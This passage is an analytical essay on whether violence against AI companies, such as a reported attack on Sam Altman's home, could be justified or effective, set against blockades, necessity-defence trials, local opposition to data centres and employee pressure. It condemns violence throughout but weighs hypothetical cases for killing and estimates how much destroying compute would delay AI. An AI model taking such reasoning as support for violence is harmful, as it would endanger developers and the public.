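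This could easily become an argument for never disobeying anyone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did a lot of good by acting without permission, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that conformity might not have done good over history as a whole. Their model also assumes that everyone has the same goals, which Tubman and the slaveholders did not.

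These are good reasons to protect dissenters, but they give little support to assassins. Tubman and Petrov are famous for saving people. One commenter on the essay said they would have preferred the victim to live in every assassination they could think of. People who fear extinction from AI also mostly share a goal, so when nearly all of them reject violence, a member who disagrees has good reason to suspect that their own reasoning is wrong.

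The curse also applies to AI companies. If several developers each decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to build, whichever goes ahead will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger. This is an argument for rules that bind every developer.

### Trust and treaties

Violence could also destroy the trust that an international agreement needs. PauseAI wants to bring politicians, companies and the public into the same discussion, and some of its staff used to work in the industry. *Rejecting Violence* predicts that after an attack, AI companies would keep anyone sympathetic to safety concerns away from their leaders, and that cautious young researchers would avoid a field with a reputation for violence. Opponents could also stage an attack and blame campaigners for it.

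People who don't share the fear of extinction make a similar argument. In Liron Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the AI engineer John Alioto debated Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at around 50 percent. Alioto urged campaigners to copy the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued publicly against nuclear weapons, rather than the Weather Underground, which bombed the US Capitol. He thinks Sagan's side is winning, because the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it had in the 1980s. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Weather Underground mainly opposed the Vietnam War, and the end of the Cold War reduced the number of weapons more than any campaigner did.

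This reply seems to me the least certain, at least for governments. Yudkowsky notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while hating each other. They had to check on each other and fear nuclear war more than they wanted an advantage, but they didn't have to like the people campaigning for limits. An attack by a lone American wouldn't stop China and the United States from agreeing if both were frightened enough of AI. Trust matters more earlier, when campaigners are still trying to get officials to listen.

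### Lawful and unlawful force

Critics also say Yudkowsky already supports violence, because he wants governments to back a treaty with military force. He doesn't deny that this is force. In a reply quoted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter*, he said that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. But he thinks the kind of force matters a great deal.

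He argues that people can foresee and avoid lawful force because it comes from a short list of known sources, whereas unlawful force can come from anyone. In his view, Altman should have to fear only the force of his country, state, county and city, and should be able to avoid even that by obeying a law against building superhuman AI.

He admits that laws can be terribly unjust and still be predictable. One reader raised the harder problem that governments don't always follow their own rules. When Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War, it claimed to be defending laws that the king had broken. If a state punishes people arbitrarily and closes every legal way to object, its force is no longer predictable or avoidable, and the case for leaving force to the state is much weaker.

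This may justify some rebellions, but it doesn't justify attacking an AI company in a democracy. Parliament was an institution with wide support and publicly stated aims. An individual with a firebomb represents nobody and can appeal to voters, courts and newspapers, even if they are too slow.

### The 2023 TIME article

Much of the argument goes back to *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, which Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every specialised chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that preventing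 extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of one.

Opponents have often misquoted this as a call to bomb data centres, which makes it sound like advice to the public. Shapira argues that nearly every law leads to force if someone keeps breaking it, so it is misleading to call a policy violent because force is its last resort. Yudkowsky adds that stating the threat clearly makes war less likely. He thinks Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because he misunderstood how other countries would respond.

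Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* raised a better objection than the misquotation, complaining that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than a nuclear war that his own proposals might cause. The headline goes further than Yudkowsky did, since he proposed accepting a risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction. But the complaint is reasonable for anyone who thinks extinction unlikely. One reader of Yudkowsky's article put the risk from AI at about 1 percent and thought his proposals were deranged at that level of risk. Another replied that even a 1 percent risk to eight billion people would justify decades of safety research. That is true, but research is much easier to justify than airstrikes.

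A commenter discussing the article on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the strikes would apply to countries that had never signed any agreement. Alioto made the same objection, and added that the article made no exception for allies or nuclear powers, and that people work in data centres. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which any of the five permanent members can veto. A clear warning wouldn't by itself make a strike legal, though it would make the strike predictable and avoidable.

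Supporters can answer that a country building superhuman AI would endanger everyone else without their consent, so either course lacks someone's consent. That argument might persuade governments to treat such a project as an attack and claim self-defence, though this would be a new and contested use of the term. Yudkowsky's distinction separates his proposal from a firebombing quite clearly, but it isn't enough to make the proposal lawful.

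### If violence would work

Suppose that one killing would certainly prevent human extinction, and nothing else could. The objections that violence is useless and that it damages trust no longer apply, because the example assumes that the attack succeeds despite any other harm it does. An absolute rule against killing would still forbid it, but following the rule would mean letting everyone die, including the person spared, which many people would find impossible to accept.

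The unilateralist's curse still shows that nobody should believe they are in the situation the example describes, even though it can't show that the killing would be wrong there. Real people never get a guarantee that a killing will save the world. They can only feel certain, as Kaczynski and the Wisconsin bombers seem to have felt. A rule of ignoring that feeling would give the right answer in practically every real case, though the wrong one in the imaginary case.

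Mowshowitz thinks it unfair to demand that people who call violence ineffective also say they would condemn it if it worked. He treats that question as a far-fetched hypothetical. The argument is that people talk about effectiveness because others dispute it, while nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong. This is a fair defence of their sincerity. But they can easily say both that violence is wrong and that it doesn't work, and an audience that includes a few desperate people needs to hear both.

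The Dossier columnist's question about what to do if democracy is too slow is less far-fetched. But a failed bill doesn't make an attack more effective or a lone attacker's judgement more reliable. People who fear extinction would have to keep trying lawful methods, knowing that these might not succeed in time, which is grim but not inconsistent.

### Whether warnings carry responsibility

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Jordyn Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect the end of the world become more willing to take extreme risks. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, notes that the Islamic State used prophecies of the apocalypse to recruit followers and excuse brutality. But the article also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost all of those roughly 100 million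 adults are peaceful, so expecting a catastrophe is a very poor predictor of violence. It could still make violence slightly more likely, and among that many people, even a slight effect might mean another attack.

Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. But the deaths did not result from attacks on AI developers, so they are weak evidence about the effects of warnings about AI. The April case is also hard to interpret because, as Mowshowitz points out, nobody knows whether what the defendant read on PauseAI's forum influenced him or whether he joined because he was already afraid.

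Warnings may still be worth giving even if they sometimes contribute to violence. A newspaper report that a company's product is deadly may inspire someone to threaten the company's managers, but most of us would still want it published. Yudkowsky argues that leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, but that important speech can't depend on what the most disturbed listener might do. Some critics give no reason to think the danger of extinction is unreal, yet want people to keep quiet about something that may be true.

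Mowshowitz wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers evil or mass murderers, or saying that the companies brought attacks on themselves, even when they believe it. He thinks it is fine to say that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die, because that describes cause and effect without assigning blame. The distinction is sensible, but an angry listener can easily conclude from the warning alone that developers are murderers. Campaigners can help by also explaining why hurting someone would not reduce the danger.

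AI executives have given the same warnings, so anyone who blames campaigners for the attack because they talked about extinction would also have to blame Altman, its victim. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

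### What the groups and Altman said

The main campaign groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in a statement by its chief executive (2026). In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and peace. It also admitted that a moderator had begun deleting the defendant's messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

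PauseAI argued that without organised, peaceful movements, more desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of the leaders of Stop AI, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, though Stop AI's own experience shows its limits. According to the group, the defendant had joined its forum months before the attack and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The group could hardly have answered differently, but nobody there could then talk him out of violence.

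Stop AI also said that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence and that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. The founders had earlier belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she had expelled them because they wanted to commit civil disobedience. Both groups reject violence, but they disagree about breaking the law.

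Altman responded to the attack with more sympathy for his critics than many of his defenders showed. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, that he welcomed good-faith criticism, and that the democratic process had to remain more powerful than companies. He asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". According to the NonZero Newsletter, he also suggested a link between the attack and a critical *New Yorker* article published a few days earlier. But the defendant had joined PauseAI's forum about two years earlier, so his worries about AI probably long predated the article.

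Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed with Altman about democracy but doubted that OpenAI was acting on that view. OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill on safety standards for frontier AI and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over serious harm. Companies are entitled to lobby, and opposing one bill doesn't mean opposing all regulation. But people have less reason to consider violence if they believe that votes and laws can restrain AI companies, and each defeat of a popular law weakens that belief.

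## Blockades, workplace pressure and local opposition

Most people who put pressure on the AI industry use no violence, though some break the law. Since 2024, activists have chained an office door shut, residents have fought data centres in nearly every American state, and employees have asked the government to help slow their own industry. Residents have had by far the most success, blocking individual data centres, but they have not stopped the development of more capable models.

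### Stop AI's blockades

In September 2024, members of Stop AI blocked a road outside one of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and the entrance to another. They blocked the entrance again in October. Stop AI planned to defend the blockades in court by arguing that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

Before the October sit-in, the group claimed that a few people could easily stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly blocking the industry's doors. But one of its organisers thought a small blockade could only annoy OpenAI and get attention, and that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. The group planned to go back after each arrest until a judge kept them in jail. If a jury then accepted their defence, they hoped to continue with the law on their side.

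The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, protesters chained OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

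The protest took place on a Saturday, so it probably kept few people from their desks. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4.5, the following Thursday. Other actions had no more visible effect. A Stop AI activist went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices to demand a meeting with its chief executive, and got no reply. In August 2026, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

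Blocking an office is a poor way to stop AI development because staff can work from home and training runs continue in data centres far away. A blockade could still matter if it drew thousands of people, but Stop AI has not managed that. About 20 members came to its press conference before the trial, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) notes that no other news outlet attended.

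### The necessity defence

Necessity excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, defendants have to show that six things are more likely than not:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to themselves or someone else.
2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. They did not create a greater danger than the one they were avoiding.
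4. They believed that what they did was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
6. They had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Someone who sincerely expects extinction can easily meet the fourth condition. The emergency is harder to prove, since nobody can say when a model will kill people. The fifth condition is also difficult to meet, because a reasonable person would have to think that sitting in front of a door might prevent extinction. Protesters also had legal alternatives if they could have moved to the pavement or campaigned for a law.

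An April 2026 ruling in an animal-rights case shows how strictly California courts apply these conditions. In *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, Simpson explains that activists had entered poultry farms after taking legal advice, hiring a vet and training volunteers. The court held that this preparation undermined the claim of an emergency, and it found no evidence that the defendant had tried a legal procedure for reporting cruelty. Stop AI announced its October sit-in in advance, which would have undermined a claim of emergency in the same way.

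The ruling did leave activists a limited defence. The court overturned two of the defendant's convictions because the jury should have been allowed to consider whether he honestly, though wrongly, believed that necessity made the trespass legal. That mistaken belief can be a defence to charges that require a specific intent, such as trespassing in order to interfere with a business, but not to a charge of refusing to leave.

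Federal courts in the western United States are even stricter. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), an appeals court held that protesters can never use necessity as a defense for breaking a law they aren't protesting against, partly because they can always ask Congress to act. People who want a treaty on AI are asking for the kind of political action the court had in mind.

Climate activists have had mixed results with the necessity defence. In 2018, a Boston judge found 13 pipeline protesters not responsible because of necessity, but only after prosecutors reduced the charges to civil infractions. In Minnesota that year, the courts allowed pipeline protesters to argue necessity, but the trial judge acquitted them for lack of evidence before they could.

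English judges often narrow the available defences before a trial starts. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that an Oxford judge ruled out the defences of proportionality and belief in consent for activists who had sprayed paint on a university building. They received suspended sentences. But jury verdicts are still hard to predict. In November 2026, a London jury cleared five climate activists of conspiring to smash a newspaper company's windows, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026). English juries don't give reasons, so an acquittal like this doesn't give later protesters a right to do the same thing.

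The first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco was a retired teacher who had taken part in the February 2025 blockade. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had summoned Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but a judge cancelled the summons. In June 2026, the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that the jurors weren't persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law.

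The 69-year-old protester faced up to a year in jail. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, which time already served reduced to about a week, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reports that she is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. Her jailing made news in several countries, so it brought the group more publicity than the blockade had, but it did not establish a right to block AI companies' doors.

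### Local opposition to data centres

Residents who oppose a data centre usually have a legal way to stop it, because the land use, water or power connection needs approval. A council that refuses permission is using lawful force, and the developer can't resume work by clearing the site, as it could with a physical blockade.

Local opposition to data centers grew quickly in early 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March, up from 396 three months earlier. It found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, with support from both parties, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

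The group's parent company, 10a Labs, sells reports on political risk, so it has some reason to look for opposition. But the group's next figures were lower, which suggests that it doesn't simply report more opposition each time. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (Jacobs, 2026) gives the group's second-quarter totals as 45 projects worth $68 billion. The number of groups had barely changed, at 843.

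Governments still continued to restrict data centres. On 14 July, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, according to S&P Global. By then, similar bills had failed in six other states and a governor had vetoed one more. Some places have adopted restrictions before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. The city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town in Minnesota, where Superior's rules don't apply.

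Most of the people arrested during these disputes were peaceful. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*, found that police had arrested at least 37 data centre protesters by early August, mostly for breaking minor rules. Gliha and Freeman report the threats against officials as well as arrests at public meetings, where residents are supposed to raise objections.

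### Cancelled, delayed or moved

Headlines about "blocked" data centres often combine projects that will never open with projects that will open late. The two have very different effects on the supply of compute.

Cancellations are much rarer. Fortune (2026) reports six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If the 2026 figure covers the same projects as Data Center Watch's 75, a little over a quarter of the disrupted projects were cancelled and the rest were delayed or unresolved. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that another research firm, Sightline Climate, had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February.

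*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the projects and blocked four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

| Period | Projects affected | Planned investment | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Fortune) | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
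| First quarter of 2026 (Data Center Watch) | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second quarter of 2026 (Jacobs) | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Third quarter of 2026 (McLaren) | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled only |

These figures cover planned projects, and developers often propose more than they build. They also don't show how much of the lost capacity moved elsewhere. Even a vote against a project may not stop it. Fortune describes a Michigan town where residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks.

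Protesters do not cause every delay. In *Data center construction delays grow*, Hiar (2026) reports Sightline's estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late. The reasons include shortages of power and grid equipment, which would have delayed many projects even without local opposition.

Meanwhile, data center construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up by almost a quarter in a year, according to *CBRE*, a Data Center Frontier article on a survey by the property firm of that name. Supply had grown by a third, but only 1.4 percent of the space was vacant, and customers had already leased about 80 percent of what was under construction. A company that loses a site therefore can't easily rent another, so cancellations could cause real delay.

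A variation on the hardware formula gives a rough idea of how much. Say that the world's AI compute would have grown *g*-fold in a year, and that opposition keeps a fraction *c* of the new chips from running anywhere. At the end of the year, the world is behind schedule by

t = ln(g / (1 + (g − 1)(1 − c))) / ln(g) years

With *g* = 2.6, preventing a tenth of the year's additions would delay frontier AI by about 24 days, and preventing a quarter would delay it by about two months. Destroying roughly 6 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of the year would have the same effect as preventing a tenth of the additions. Nobody knows the value of *c*, but it must be lower than the American figures imply, because some projects move and much of the world's compute is in other countries. Still, residents who objected at planning meetings may have delayed frontier AI by days or weeks, and no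 attack has been shown to have delayed it that long.

### Pressure from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated 28 July 2026 and signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees did not threaten to strike or resign, but governments and employers had reason to listen because they know things that outside campaigners can only guess at. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

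Besides speaking out, staff can threaten to quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This is the industry's clearest example of staff power, although the staff used it to restore a chief executive who wanted to move fast. A company can hire guards to deal with a blockade, but it can't make its researchers come to work, and nobody else knows its systems as well.

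Employees have the most leverage when nearly all of them join in. Several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left in 2024, and the company broke up their team and kept releasing models. When people resign one at a time, the remaining staff may be less inclined to object.

Staff pressure is also limited because other companies can take over the work. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies took over the work. A walkout at one AI company would likewise help its rivals. A letter signed across the industry avoids this problem in principle, but a walkout could hold back the whole field only if both American and Chinese researchers took part.

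Employees also have a lot to lose. Many own shares whose value depends on their company's growth, and US labour law protects strikes over pay and conditions but probably not strikes over what a company chooses to build. Employees' leverage should also shrink as AI does more of the research.

Company leaders did start to call for a slowdown that autumn. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did so in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

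If every developer obeyed, one such wait could delay AI as much as losing 15 to 21 percent of the world's compute would under the hardware formula. No attacker could plausibly cause a loss that large, and companies could spend the wait on safety work. But in early December the wait was only a proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the idea "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI and Anthropic released new frontier models in November, two months after their leaders backed a slowdown.

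It is hard to tell how much the employees' letter influenced any of this. The leaders could see how quickly their models were improving, and each had an interest in rules that would also bind the others. The letter at least made it harder to dismiss a slowdown as an idea from people who don't understand AI.

### Whether violence helped

The dates don't fit well with the idea that fear after the Indianapolis shooting turned councils against data centres. The record quarter for blocked and delayed projects ended on 31 March, six days before the shooting, and the total for the next three months was about half as large. Intimidation could still have changed a few votes, since we can't tell from a refusal what a councillor was afraid of. But no published account credits any of the four main attacks since autumn 2025 with stopping a project.

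Residents have succeeded in opposing local projects because a council can give them what they want and they live close enough to notice if the developer comes back. These advantages don't apply to halting frontier AI development, since no council can forbid a company to train a model in another state or country. Research on mass nonviolent campaigns also doesn't show that similar methods would win a treaty to halt it.

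The federal government may also push back. President Trump said communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have begun to fight local opposition and win.

### When companies lobby against the rules

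Some critics think it is unfair to tell people to rely on the law when AI companies spend so much to shape it. Platformer reports that while California was considering SB 53, a bill requiring frontier developers to disclose more about safety, OpenAI had a subpoena delivered to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported the bill. The company was looking into whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. California's governor had already vetoed a stronger safety bill that OpenAI opposed. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, put more than $100 million behind a political group that supports candidates opposed to strict AI laws.

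This objection is serious. Hardly any campaigners have that kind of money, so the usual reply, that they are free to lobby too, doesn't really answer it. A better reply is that the companies often lose. SB 53 became law in September 2025, New York's moratorium took effect even though the industry had strong reasons to oppose it, and hundreds of local groups have beaten or delayed much richer developers.

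Critics can fairly answer that none of these laws prevents anyone from training a more capable model, and that lobbying may be most effective against the laws that would. But this is a reason to limit companies' political spending, or to use methods that depend less on persuading legislators, such as ballot measures. Seventeen measures on data centres advanced towards the ballot in the 2026 election cycle, according to Data Center Watch. Companies can pay for advertisements against a ballot measure, but they have to persuade voters, many of whom already distrust them.
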